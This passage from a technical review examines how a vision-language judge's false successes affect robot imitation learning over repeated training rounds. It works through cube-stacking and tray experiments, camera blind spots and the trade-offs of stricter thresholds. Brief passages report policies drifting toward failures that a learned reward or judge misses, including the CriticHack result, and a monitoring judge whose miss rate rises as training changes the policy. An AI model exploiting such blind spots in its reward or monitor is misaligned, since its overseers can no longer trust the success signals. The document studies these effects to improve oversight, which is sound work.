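The kind of failure also matters. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) compared two kinds of defect in a simpler simulator, with 40% of the episodes defective. Every policy trained on 150 episodes, so the defective ones replaced good ones. Early releases lowered the policy's success rate by 27 points, from 62.7% with clean data to 36.0%. Subtler defects, which were shaky movements, detours and episodes cut short, lowered it by 17 points, from 72.0% to 55.3%. Bedi treats these figures as preliminary because some results varied by up to 20 points between runs.

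The drop to 36.0% is close to the ideal model's prediction of about 38% (60% of 62.7%). For the bowl, the same model predicted about 20%, far above the policy's actual 3.3%.

In a cleaner comparison, Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) corrupted a random 20% of the recorded states and actions in a simulated picking task and trained an ordinary behavior cloning policy on the corrupted data (*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*).

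| Error added to the corrupted values | Policy success |
|---|---|
| Random, centered on zero (uniform) | 74.8% |
| Random, centered on zero (Gaussian) | 44.4% |
| Random, centered on either +0.4 or −0.4 | 45.4% |
| Random, centered on +0.4 (Gaussian) | 8.8% |
| Random, centered on +0.4 (uniform) | 0.0% |

Shifts of 0.4 did little extra harm when they went in both directions but ruined the policy when they all went the same way.

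The reason is simple for a policy trained to minimize squared error, which learns roughly the average action recorded in each situation. Suppose the right action is $a^\star$, and a share $p$ of $n$ recordings have a constant error $b$ plus some random noise. The average is then

$$\bar a \approx a^\star + pb + \text{random error of order } \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

More data shrinks only the random part of the cloned policy's error. If a fraction $p = 0.2$ of the training data is failures labeled as successes, and their actions are all off by $b = 0.4$ in the same direction, the learned action stays off by 0.08 however much data is added. If half of those errors are +0.4 and half are −0.4, they cancel.

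This experiment corrupted isolated time steps rather than whole failed episodes, but the same logic should apply to a judge's mistakes. If a judge labels a variety of failures as successes, their wrong movements will partly cancel, but if it always makes this mistake with the same failure, such as the hover, every false success pushes the policy in the same direction at the same moment.

Consistent errors can be hard to filter out, too. In the simpler simulator, a nearest-neighbor filter detected early releases with a score of 0.86 and raised the policy's success from 36.0% to 48.0%. Trajectory alignment scored 0.76 and raised success to only 37.3%. In the bowl experiment, however, trajectory alignment did far better than nearest neighbors. A filter that works well on one task may do little on another, so developers have to train a policy on the filtered data to find out whether it helps.

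Another option is to estimate each episode's effect on training directly. *RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the change that each recorded moment would make to the policy with the change that similar moments from known good episodes would make. It then drops episodes that tend to change the policy in a different direction. On real robots, this raised the average success rate from 35.0% to 67.5%. Many of the errors it targets, such as mistimed sensor readings, can occur in successful episodes, where even a perfect judge of success would miss them.

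### Policies that average and policies that sample

Averaging removes jitter, but it can blend two good actions into a bad one. If half the episodes pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the averaged path runs into it. Bedi had to give the bowl policy the current phase of the task as an input, because otherwise it averaged moving up with moving down and did neither properly. When the choice is between holding and releasing, an averaging policy tends to do whichever is more common in the data.

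Many current robot policies learn a distribution over actions and sample from it, rather than averaging the actions in their data. A diffusion policy, for example, starts from random noise and refines it into an action. This lets it go left or right around an obstacle without hitting it, but it can also reproduce a minority of bad actions that an averaging policy would ignore.

The difference could be large in the bowl data, where releases are spread over 40 steps. A policy that copied the chance of release at each step would rarely let go at any particular step, but it would have an 80% chance of dropping the bowl at some point during the lift. An averaging policy that could see its gripper would never drop it.

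The picking experiment gave a similar result. With the Gaussian errors, ordinary cloning succeeded 44.4% of the time and a diffusion policy 25.8%. After the researchers repaired the data, the diffusion policy succeeded 97.4% of the time and ordinary cloning 90.5%. A third method, implicit behavior cloning, which learns to score possible actions, succeeded 3.0% of the time on the noisy data. It was also the weakest on the repaired data, at 44.6%, so noise was not the only reason it did poorly.

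Even real successes can be bad examples for a policy that samples its actions. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, started with demonstrations that all succeeded but used different strategies, some of which the robot couldn't repeat reliably. In a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg, diffusion policies trained on all the demonstrations succeeded 79.9% of the time on average. Adding the robot's own successful episodes raised this to 88.2%. Removing the demonstrations that resembled the robot's failures did better, at 94.4%.

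Mixing different ways of doing a task can itself lower a policy's success rate. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a similar task with demonstrations from skilled and less skilled operators. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, the policy succeeded 57% of the time on skilled data, 52% on less skilled data and 47% on an even mix. If each demonstration had been as useful in the mix as it was separately, the mix would have done at least as well as the less skilled data. Some of the harm from false successes might therefore come from the conflict between two behaviors, as well as from copying a bad one.

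Longer episodes also get more weight because they supply more training data. In the even mix, the less skilled operators' slower demonstrations supplied 66% of the training sequences. Failures often run until the time limit, so false successes can be overweighted in the same way. If Bedi's bowl policy trained on full-length episodes, failures made up 80% of the episodes but about 86% of the time steps.

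### When failures did little harm

Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, found that including many failures had almost no effect. They collected 50 successful and 50 failed human demonstrations of lifting a cube in a simulator. They then trained ACT, a policy that predicts a sequence of upcoming actions at once, and tested the policy from each of five training runs on 100 attempts. They also ranked the failures by how much they differed from the successes, using the attention patterns inside a modified version of ACT.

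| Training data | ACT success |
|---|---|
| 50 successes | 71.0% ± 3.4 |
| plus 10 random failures | 72.8% ± 5.6 |
| plus the 10 failures most like successes | 74.2% ± 7.4 |
| plus 10 failures from the middle of the ranking | 76.0% ± 5.7 |
| plus the 10 failures least like successes | 70.4% ± 7.4 |
| plus all 50 failures | 71.6% ± 5.2 |

With all 50 failures included, precision was only 50%, yet the success rate didn't fall. Results varied too much between runs to rule out a true loss of five or six points, or to show that any group of failures helped. But a collapse like the one in the bowl experiment would have been obvious.

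One likely reason is that people fail in many different ways, so the failures shared no single wrong action. This is a guess, because Miyamoto and colleagues don't break the failures down by type. The policy also still had all 50 successes, since the failures were added to them, and the failed attempts may have included useful examples of reaching for the cube. The modified version of ACT reached 77.8% with the failures and 74.2% without them. But it used correct labels to tell successes from failures, and a false success has the wrong label.

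Imperfect data can even be essential when good data is scarce. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a maze task with 50 smooth paths and 5,000 jittery ones from a planner that uses less compute. It reports success rates of at least 99% for policies trained on both sets, while a policy trained after filtering out the jittery paths moved smoothly but performed poorly. The jittery paths still contained useful information about how to get through the maze.

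Few experiments flip the labels. *PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Its robot policy learns from short stretches of action that a separate model has labeled positive or negative. The policy trains on both kinds, with the label as an input, and the developers set the label to positive at deployment. On one benchmark, the policy succeeded 87.0% of the time with the original labels, 83.8% with a random 10% of them flipped, and 82.7% with 20% flipped.

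Flipping a fifth of the labels removed 4.3 of the 5.3 points that the original labels had added over completely shuffled ones, which gave 81.7%. Only 30% of the stretches were originally positive, so after 20% of all labels were flipped, about 37% of the stretches marked positive were really negative. The policy still performed well mainly because it had other things to learn from, including human demonstrations that the researchers left unchanged and sampled three times as often. The flips were also random, and Zhao and colleagues warn that systematic labeling errors are a different risk, which this test doesn't cover.

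## Cube placement: six rounds of training on a judge's choices

Guan and colleagues tested random and systematic labeling errors in the same training loop. They trained a simulated robot arm for six rounds on the episodes that a vision-language judge accepted as successes. They repeated the training with the simulator's true outcomes as labels, with random errors, and with as many errors as the judge made, but on other episodes. This is probably the most direct test yet of how false successes affect training over repeated rounds.

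### The arm and its controller

The arm picks up a red cube, four centimeters wide, and has one of two tasks. In the stacking task, it must leave the cube on top of a green one. In the tray task, it must leave the cube in an open tray with a rim two centimeters above its floor. An episode succeeds only if the cube is in the right place, lies still and is out of the gripper. The simulator checks all three conditions, so the researchers knew the true outcome of every episode.

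The policy is much simpler than a modern robot model. A fixed script moves the arm, and the policy chooses only a few settings per episode: whether to go to the goal or to the bare table, how far off-center to place the cube, how low to bring it, whether to open the gripper, and how far to back away. The starting policy goes to the table 10% of the time. When it goes to the goal, it keeps hold of the cube 20% of the time.

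These choices produce several types of failure. Of 300 tray episodes from the starting policy, 207 succeeded and 47 ended in a hover. Another 21 left the cube beside the tray, 10 behind it and 10 at its edge. The other 5 ended with the gripper still holding the cube, almost at the floor.

In each round, the policy runs 100 episodes in new scenes, and the researchers refit it to the episodes that a filter accepts. The refit policy makes each yes-or-no choice about as often as it occurred in the accepted episodes, and simple curves describe the offsets and heights. This is success-filtered behavior cloning with a few averages and probabilities in place of a neural network's weights. After six rounds, the researchers ran 100 more episodes and counted the real successes. They repeated each run with five random seeds.

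### What the two judges get wrong

The judges are two open vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3.8-27B (27 billion). Each judge sees the robot's instruction and a single image of the final scene, and has to answer whether the robot completed the instruction. It accepts the episode if "yes" is at least as probable as "no". The image comes from either a low camera in front of the goal, facing the robot, or a higher one at an oblique angle. Two judges, two tasks and two cameras make eight settings.

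Before any training, the researchers staged 348 final scenes and photographed each from four directions. The larger judge accepted about 10% of the failures and the smaller one about 21%, but these errors were concentrated in particular combinations of camera angle and type of failure. The judges tended to accept hovering cubes when viewed from the oblique camera, and cubes lying on the table behind the goal when viewed from the front camera, where the goal can block the view. In the main set of tray images from the front camera, the smaller judge accepted all 17 cubes behind the tray and all 51 real successes.

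A judge can also accept a failure despite reporting the evidence against it. In a test on the staged scenes, nine judges answered separate questions, such as whether the gripper was holding the cube. Some answered that it was and still accepted the episode.

For each setting, the researchers then fixed a list of target failures, the types that the judge was most likely to accept. The setting with the larger judge, the tray task and the front camera seemed to have no blind spot, because the judge had accepted no failures there.

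### Random errors and real ones

The truth filter, which keeps exactly the real successes, brought the policy to 97.0% success. The policy could not reach 100% because refitting always leaves at least a 2% chance of getting each yes-or-no choice wrong.

Another filter took the true success labels and flipped some at random. Its true-positive and false-positive rates matched the judge's on 100 episodes from the starting policy and stayed fixed throughout the run. These random errors did little harm. Final success was between 94.6% and 96.4%, and the share of target failures differed from the truth filter's by −0.8 to +1.4 percentage points.

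That fits the odds rule for evenly spread errors. Under the lenient judge A, a policy that starts at 65% would reach 90% after one round and 98% after two, so six rounds are more than enough. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where random errors mostly delay training, while systematic false positives can halt or reverse it.

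The judges' real errors did more damage. In six of the seven settings with a known blind spot, target failures were 0.6 to 14.0 points higher with the judge filter than with the truth filter. Final success ranged from 75.6% to 96.4%.

In six of the seven settings, the judge filter reduced target failures by 2.2 to 14.6 points from their starting level, though usually by less than the truth filter did. But with the smaller judge on the tray task with the front camera, target failures rose by 7.8 points. In these failures, the robot left the cube behind the tray, which the judge had accepted as readily as successes. A learned visual reward can have the same effect. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a robot's successes and its wrong-object failures rose together.

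### The same errors, shuffled

Unlike a judge, the random-error filter spreads its errors evenly. Its error rates also stay fixed, while a judge's can change with the policy. A drop in success under the judge filter could therefore come from a higher error rate, from errors that do more harm, or from both.

To separate these explanations, Guan and colleagues shuffled the judge's verdicts in a later experiment. In every round, the judge labeled the new batch as usual. The researchers counted how many real successes and how many failures it had accepted, then accepted the same number of each at random. This changed which episodes were accepted but kept the batch's TPR, FPR, precision and accuracy the same.

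The 300 tray episodes show why this could matter. A judge that accepted all 207 successes, all 10 cubes behind the tray and nothing else would have an FPR of 10/93, or about 11%. Cubes behind the tray would rise from 3.3% of all episodes to 4.6% of the accepted ones. After shuffling, the training data would still contain 10 failures, but on average only about one would be a cube behind the tray, reducing that type's share to 0.5%. About five would be hovers, whose share would fall from 15.7% to 2.3%. The shares of all other failure types would fall too.

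*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes class-conditional label errors, whose probability depends only on an example's true class, from instance-dependent errors, whose probability depends on the example itself. Shuffling makes a judge's instance-dependent errors class-conditional while keeping their totals the same.

Human labelers also make instance-dependent errors. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid people to label small photographs, and the mistakes depended on the individual image as well as its class. These labels were harder for models to learn from than labels with synthetic class-dependent errors.

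The table gives the final results of the shuffling experiment, with the largest difference in target failures first.

| Judge, task and camera | Target failures, judge's errors | Target failures, shuffled | Difference in points (95% interval) | Success, judge's errors | Success, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, tray, front | 15.4% | 1.2% | 14.2 (6.0 to 21.4) | 75.8% | 92.8% |
| Larger, tray, oblique | 16.0% | 10.0% | 6.0 (4.6 to 7.8) | 83.4% | 88.2% |
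| Larger, stacking, oblique | 5.6% | 2.0% | 3.6 (1.6 to 5.6) | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Smaller, stacking, oblique | 5.6% | 2.4% | 3.2 (0.8 to 5.8) | 85.6% | 93.8% |
| Smaller, stacking, front | 4.2% | 2.6% | 1.6 (−1.4 to 5.4) | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| Smaller, tray, oblique | 3.4% | 2.8% | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| Larger, stacking, front | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2 (0.0 to 0.6) | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Larger, tray, front | 3.2% | 3.0% | 0.2 (−3.2 to 3.2) | 94.4% | 95.0% |

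Four of the eight differences in target failures are clearly above zero. The other four are small or too uncertain to support a conclusion. Averaged over all eight settings, the policies succeeded 88.8% of the time with the judge's own errors and 93.8% with shuffled errors.

The target lists probably understate the harm. In the two stacking settings with the oblique camera, shuffling raised success by at least about twice as much as it lowered target failures. The lists left out failures in which the gripper still held the cube, almost touching the support. In the earlier experiment, these made up roughly a third of the failures the judges accepted.

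In the worst setting, the five runs with the judge's own errors ended with 15, 0, 10, 31 and 21 cubes behind the tray per 100 episodes. With shuffled errors, the counts were 0, 0, 0, 6 and 0. A judge that accepts a type of failure at the same rate as successes doesn't change the ratio between them, so chance has a large influence when each round contains at most 100 accepted episodes.

The refitting may also have raised the number. If $k$ of $n$ accepted episodes made a given choice, the next policy makes it with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. So if 6 of 75 accepted episodes put the cube on the table, the next policy does so 9.1% of the time instead of 8.0%. Several rounds can add several percentage points, unless the filter removes the table placements again, as the truth filter always does.

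Shuffling helped much less with the larger judge, the tray task and the oblique camera, where target failures stayed at 10.0%. This is probably because the judge came to accept almost all the remaining failures. Shuffling can only swap accepted failures for rejected ones, so it changes little when few failures are rejected.

These results show the effect of shuffling on the whole loop. The error counts match within each batch, but after the first round the two policies differ, and so do their failures and the judge's error rates on those failures. Part of the benefit may therefore come from fewer errors in later rounds. The intervals also rest on only five runs per setting and aren't adjusted for the eight comparisons.

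### A shuffled control for language models

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a similar difference in language models, which they trained by reinforcement learning to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The judge was a second language model, which they made strict enough to reject many correct answers. The rejections were concentrated in certain kinds of question, such as the capitals of former states like Yugoslavia.

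They then trained some models on a copy of one judge's rejections and others on a scrambled copy, with the same number of rejections placed on arbitrary questions. To measure how far the errors spread, they divided the effect on new questions by the effect on the training questions. The result was 0.26 for the unscrambled copy and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for the scrambled one.

A very small number of consistent errors was enough to make a model refuse most questions of one kind that it had previously got right. Of the 750 training questions, 12 asked for the capital of a former state and got a correct answer from the untrained model. Yue and Vance varied how many of those 12 correct answers were rejected and changed no other verdicts. When none were rejected, a trained Llama model refused to answer 31% of the new former-state questions that it had previously got right. It refused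 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all 12 were.

Those errors are false rejections. The same study also tested false positives that followed no pattern. One grader rewarded a fixed, arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After the models trained with this grader, it rewarded 83–85% of their wrong answers to the training questions, because they had memorized which wrong answers it rewarded. On new questions, it rewarded 35–36% of their wrong answers, as expected by chance.

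The cube policy can't memorize exceptions in this way, because it doesn't take the individual scene into account when it chooses its settings. A large neural policy might, but an error it memorized for one scene would do little harm in others. Either kind of policy can learn a general pattern from an error that recurs whenever the cube is behind the tray.

### Which measurements predicted the harm

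If it matters this much which failures a judge accepts, the judge's overall error rates should predict the harm only loosely. After the experiment, Guan and colleagues compared the effect of shuffling in the eight settings with several measures from the staged scenes.

| Measured before training | Rank correlation with the extra target failures |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.62 |
| Acceptance of target failures minus acceptance of all failures | 0.46 |
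| Acceptance of target failures divided by acceptance of successes | 0.41 |
| Accuracy | −0.34 |

The FPR had a stronger rank correlation than accuracy did, as the arithmetic of filtering would suggest. But with only eight settings, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant by the usual test, and these settings aren't independent, since they share judges, tasks and cameras. The researchers also chose the measures after seeing the results and didn't test whether one predicts better than another.

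The judge with the lower FPR averaged over tasks and cameras can still produce the worse policy for a particular task and camera. The larger judge's average FPR on the staged scenes was about half the smaller one's. But on the tray task with the oblique camera, the policy trained on the larger judge's choices succeeded 83.4% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the policy trained on the smaller judge's choices. In that setting, the larger judge had accepted 18 of 40 target failures and the smaller one 12.

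The researchers also tried to forecast each run in detail. They applied the repeated-filtering rule to the failure types in the first batch and held each type's acceptance rate at its value in the staged scenes. Their forecasts of target failures were off by 5.1 points on average, compared with 7.8 points for a forecast of no change. Using acceptance rates from the first training batch instead reduced the average error to 3.9 points.

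The worst forecast was for the larger judge on the tray task with the oblique camera. The rule predicted that 0.3% of final episodes would be target failures, but 16.0% were. In the staged scenes, the judge had accepted these failures 45% as often as successes. At that rate, six rounds would cut the ratio of these failures to successes to less than 1% of its starting value. But in training, the judge accepted them 82% as often as successes in the first batch and 97% as often in the fifth. At a constant 97%, six rounds would have reduced the ratio by only about a sixth.

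The staged scenes can also overestimate this figure. For the larger judge on the stacking task with the front camera, it was 71% in the staged scenes and 7% in the first training batch. A name such as "hover" or "behind" covers many cube positions, and the staged scenes included only a few of them.

### Fewer failures, but harder ones to see

The staged scenes could miss a lot, even in the setting that seemed to have no blind spot. With the front camera and the tray task, the larger judge had rejected every hover in the main set, but once training began, hovers made up 81% of the failures it accepted.

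The staged hovers had all been above the rim of the tray. During training, the arm also stopped lower, with the bottom of the cube inside the tray but not on its floor. When the camera is low and in front, the tray's wall can hide the gap under the cube, so the final image looks much like a success. Guan and colleagues confirmed this by staging both kinds of hover in the same 40 scenes. The judge accepted none of the 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of the 160 below it. When the camera was directly overhead, the judge accepted none of either kind.

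They then asked how this blind spot would affect a judge that only monitors the policy. In a separate experiment with 20 seeds, they trained the policy with the truth filter and recorded the judge's verdicts without using them. For comparison, they left one policy unchanged and refitted another to all of its episodes, good and bad. The figures cover five rounds, with 10,000 episodes for each policy.

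| | Starting policy | Refitted to all episodes | Truth filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Episodes that end in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Episodes that end in an accepted hover | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Share of hovers that the judge accepts | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Share of hovers below the rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

The truth filter made the policy far better and cut the number of accepted hovers by more than four-fifths. But the judge accepted half of the hovers that still occurred, compared with less than a third without the filter, an increase of 18.9 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 28.1).

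For a training loop, the fall in accepted hovers matters more than the rise in the judge's miss rate. If the judge accepts every real success, hovers make up about 7% of the successes and hovers it accepts under the starting policy, and less than 1% under the trained one. For someone who relies on the judge to flag failed episodes, the higher miss rate matters too, because the judge is more likely to miss a hover when one occurs.

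The judge hardly changed. It accepted 86% of the starting policy's hovers below the rim and 6% of those above it. Applying those rates to the trained policy's mix of hovers gives an overall acceptance rate of 48%, close to the 49% observed when all seeds are pooled. Almost all of the increase in acceptance therefore came from the larger share of hovers below the rim.

The policy also did not learn to fool the judge, since its training did not use the judge's verdicts. In an earlier experiment with the same judge, task and camera, the judge accepted 48% of hovers from a policy trained on the judge's choices and 49% of hovers from a policy trained on the truth.

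A likely cause is that the controller uses one distribution of heights for all episodes at the goal, whether or not the gripper opens. Successful episodes tend to release the cube at lower heights, so refitting to them lowers the whole distribution. The training data contains no hovers, but the arm still hovers occasionally because of the 2% floor on holding the cube, and it now hovers at lower heights.

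More than half of the increase came from refitting alone. The policy refitted to every episode had no information about success and didn't improve, but the judge's acceptance rate for its hovers still rose by 10.3 points. The truth filter added another 8.6 points. One reason is the fitted curve's tilt toward low heights, and another is repeated fitting to small batches. The average height fell from 26.9 mm in the first batch to 23.8 mm in the last.

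The remaining errors change in a similar way in language models. Like Rajput and colleagues, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared separate models rather than successive rounds in *Variation in Verification*. One verifier rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. The stronger models made fewer obvious mistakes, such as self-contradictions.

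### From a script to a neural policy

Both tasks are simulated, and the policy has far fewer ways to fail than a neural network that controls every movement. The monitoring result comes from one judge, one task and one camera, and the researchers revised that experiment after seeing earlier results. A neural policy might also learn separate heights for holding and releasing the cube, in which case successful training might not push the remaining hovers below the rim.

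Guan and colleagues tried one neural policy in a pilot with a single seed. They trained a diffusion policy on 300 scripted stacking demonstrations and stopped training early, when it succeeded in 368 of 500 episodes. They then filtered its episodes in several ways, retrained the policy once on each selection, and tested each version in 200 new scenes.

| Episodes used for retraining | Success |
|---|---|
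| None (early policy) | 77.5% |
| Random selection | 93.5% |
| Accepted by the smaller judge | 97.0% |
| Real successes only | 97.5% |

Random selection gained 16 percentage points, compared with 20 for the truth filter. Most of the improvement probably came from further training, since the early policy had not finished learning. The judge filter and the truth filter differed by half a point, which is one episode in 200.

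The pilot revealed little about the judge's blind spots, because this policy rarely failed in the ways the judge tends to miss. Of its 132 failures, 83 left the cube beside the goal, and in 38 the arm never grasped it. Only 3 were hovers, and 1 left the cube behind the goal. As a result, filtering by the judge's labels worked nearly as well as filtering by the true outcomes.

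## What a stricter judge gains and loses

The simplest way to keep false successes out of the training data is to make the judge stricter. Many judges produce a probability of success, and the developers choose the threshold above which an episode counts as a success. A higher threshold rejects more failures, which lowers the false-positive rate (FPR), but it also rejects more real successes, which lowers recall.

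### The price of removing a failure

A policy that succeeds 10% of the time produces about 10 successes and 90 failures in 100 episodes. The lenient judge A accepts about 9.5 of the successes and 18 of the failures. The strict judge B accepts about 5.5 of the successes and 2.6 of the failures. Failures make up 65% of the episodes judge A accepts and 32% of those judge B accepts.

Switching from A to B loses 4 successes here and removes about 15 failures. With a better policy, the same switch is a much worse trade-off.

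| Base success rate | Judge A keeps | Judge B keeps | Successes lost per failure removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 successes, 18 failures | 5.5 successes, 2.6 failures | 0.26 |
| 50% | 47.5 successes, 10 failures | 27.5 successes, 1.4 failures | 2.3 |
| 90% | 85.5 successes, 2 failures | 49.5 successes, 0.3 failures | 21 |

The last column follows from the base success rate $s$ and the two judges' error rates:

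$$\frac{\text{successes lost}}{\text{failures removed}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B}{\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B}$$

For these two judges the second factor is always about 2.3, so the price rises in proportion to the policy's odds of success.

If episodes are easy to collect, the developers can replace the lost successes by collecting more. Judge B needs about 173 episodes to accept 9.5 successes, and it also accepts about 4.4 failures. More episodes don't help judge A in the same way, because its accepted failures grow as fast as its accepted successes. On a real robot, though, the number of episodes may be fixed. With 20 episodes and a 10% success rate, judge B accepts no real successes in 32% of batches, compared with 14% for judge A.

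### Which successes disappear

Extra episodes make up for lost successes only if the judge rejects successes at random. More likely, it rejects the ones that are hard to judge, such as those where the gripper partly hides the cube or an object ends up at an odd angle.

Suppose a tenth of a policy's successes are unusual, and a strict judge accepts 60% of the usual ones but only 10% of the unusual ones. Its recall is then 55%, the same as judge B's. If the policy copies the accepted episodes exactly, the unusual share of its successes falls from 10% to 1.8% after one round and 0.3% after two. A developer who measured the judge's recall on the latest episodes would see it rise to almost 60%, because the policy now rarely produces the unusual successes that the judge mostly rejects.

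An unusual success can lead to a better method. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to put a bowl on a plate. In the demonstrations, the arm always approached the bowl from the left. The policy rarely tried the right side, but the judge accepted the attempts that worked. After reinforcement learning, the policy consistently approached from the right, and its success rate had risen from 51.7% to 83.3%. A judge that rejected right-side grasps as unfamiliar would have suppressed the new method, and it would do the same in a cloning loop.

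Strict criteria can also contain accidental requirements. Gumbsch and colleagues tuned a judge's written instruction on three demonstrations of a robot closing a box. Under one version, the judge accepted an episode only if the robot had also lifted the box off the table, which isn't part of the task. The harm seems to have been small here, since policies trained with different versions of the instruction reached similar success rates.

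There is some evidence that variety itself matters. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) compared robot training sets that differed in how varied their movements were, and reported correlations of 0.74 to 1.00 between its measure of variety and the success of the resulting policies. These correlations don't prove that the variety caused the success.

How much data a policy can lose also depends heavily on the task. *ATHENA* (2026) filters robot demonstrations by their estimated influence on the policy rather than by success. These are its results for four tasks from a benchmark of 50:

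| Share of data removed | Click a bell | Rank blocks by color | Grab a roller | Hit a block with a hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 16% | 99% | 60% |
| 25% | 83% | 45% | 100% | 62% |
| 50% | 90% | 14% | 93% | 62% |
| 75% | 92% | 5% | 79% | 28% |
| 90% | 91% | 0% | 64% | 17% |

The bell policy did best when trained on a quarter of the data. The block-ranking policy, whose task has three stages, improved with light filtering but lost all of that gain when the filtering became stricter.

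### A higher threshold, a veto and a second camera

In their cube experiments, Guan and colleagues tested three ways of making a judge stricter. They set each one in advance, using the staged scenes.

- For the stricter threshold, they found the failure type that the judge most often accepted, then used the lowest threshold at which it accepted no more than 5% of those failures.
- The grasp veto asked the judge separately whether the gripper was still holding the cube, and rejected the episode if the answer was yes.
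- The second view showed the judge another camera's image of every episode it had accepted, and kept the episode only if the judge accepted it again.

The table shows final success after six rounds. The separation score is the chance that the judge rates a random success above a random failure of the type it most often accepts. The truth filter reached 97.0%.

| Judge, task and camera | Separation | Judge alone | Stricter threshold | Grasp veto | Second view |
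|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, stacking, oblique | 0.988 | 85.6% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Larger, tray, oblique | 0.980 | 84.6% | 95.4% | 91.6% | 95.6% |
| Larger, stacking, oblique | 0.970 | 87.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Smaller, stacking, front | 0.940 | 91.4% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 93.8% |
| Smaller, tray, oblique | 0.820 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 97.4% |
| Larger, stacking, front | 0.652 | 95.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
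| Smaller, tray, front | 0.485 | 75.6% | 89.2% | 84.4% | 94.0% |
| Larger, tray, front | none | 95.6% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 97.4% |

In the first three settings, the judge's scores separated successes from failures almost perfectly, but the usual threshold of 0.5 was too low. Raising it added 10.6 to 11.4 points.

In the fourth setting, the stricter threshold cut success from 91.4% to 72.8%, even though the separation was similar, at 0.94. The threshold had to rise to 0.995 to reject the cubes behind the goal, and only about a third of the successes in the staged scenes scored that high. Separation is an average over pairs of episodes, so a good score doesn't guarantee that any single threshold rejects nearly all the failures and keeps most of the successes. Success was even lower with the grasp veto, at 71.0%.

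The smaller batches explain part of this drop. About 57% of the starting policy's stacking episodes succeeded, so a third of the successes would be 19 per round. Smoothing in the refitting step means that a policy fitted to 19 perfect episodes still goes to the table about 5% of the time and keeps hold of the cube about 5% of the time. That alone would limit success to about 91%, compared with 96% for a policy fitted to all 57 successes. The cause of the rest of the drop has not been established, but hovers may have kept passing, since the researchers had set the threshold only against cubes behind the goal.

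In the seventh setting, the judge's scores didn't separate successes from cubes behind the tray at all, but the stricter threshold still raised success from 75.6% to 89.2%. Some of this gain may be luck, because results in this setting varied widely between runs. In the last setting, the rule produced a threshold of 0.22, which made the "stricter" judge more lenient than before.

The second view was the most dependable of the three, with final success between 93.8% and 97.4% in every setting. It needs another camera and another query for each episode that passes the first check. In the seventh setting, Guan and colleagues tested whether the benefit came only from keeping fewer episodes. They kept as many episodes as the second view would have, but chose those with the highest scores from the first camera. Success reached 81.2%, compared with 94.0% for the second view, so the extra image helped.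 The evidence that a second view beats a stricter threshold is weaker. The second view's advantage over the threshold in the seventh setting was 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 10.2, and it had no advantage in the two other settings with poor separation.

Adding a second check can work better than making one check stricter, because two checks can make different mistakes. If judge A checked each episode from two cameras, and its errors on the two views were independent, it would accept 90% of successes and 4% of failures. It would then be about as selective as judge B, which accepts only 55% of successes.

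Real errors aren't independent, so the choice of camera matters. With the front camera, the larger judge accepted most of the 160 staged hovers below the tray's rim. It accepted only 16 with the side camera but all 160 with the oblique camera, so adding the oblique camera would have caught none of these errors.

Another way to use more compute on each verdict is to ask the judge the same question several times. On a carrot-placing task, Zhang and colleagues used one, three or five votes from their largest judge. Training with one vote raised the policy's success by 6.9 points, while five votes raised it by 13.8 but took more than twice the compute. Repeated votes can average out inconsistent answers, but they don't help the judge see a gap that the tray wall hides in every image.

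Some newer judges seem well suited to a strict threshold. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge that reads ten frames of an episode and outputs a calibrated probability of success. On 268 held-out episodes from one robot model, it scored 0.993 at separating successes from failures. However, this test set is too small to set a very low FPR, because 1% of 268 episodes is fewer than three. A weak policy may need an FPR of 0.6%. To be 95% confident that the judge achieves this, a developer would have to test it on about 500 failures and find that it accepted none.

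### Rewriting the instruction

Developers can also make a judge stricter by changing its instructions. The tuned judge that Li and colleagues cite in their survey is the one Gumbsch and colleagues used for placing a can. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instruction after seeing its mistakes. The published results for four tasks show how different the outcomes were:

| Task | Recall before | Recall after | FPR before | FPR after |
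|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a can | 100% | 68.8% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 41.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Put a round nut on a peg | 0.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 33.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0% |

Recall rose in two of the tasks because the original instruction had led the judge to miss almost every success. A better description of the goal can reduce both false positives and missed successes, whereas a higher threshold always reduces false positives by missing more successes.

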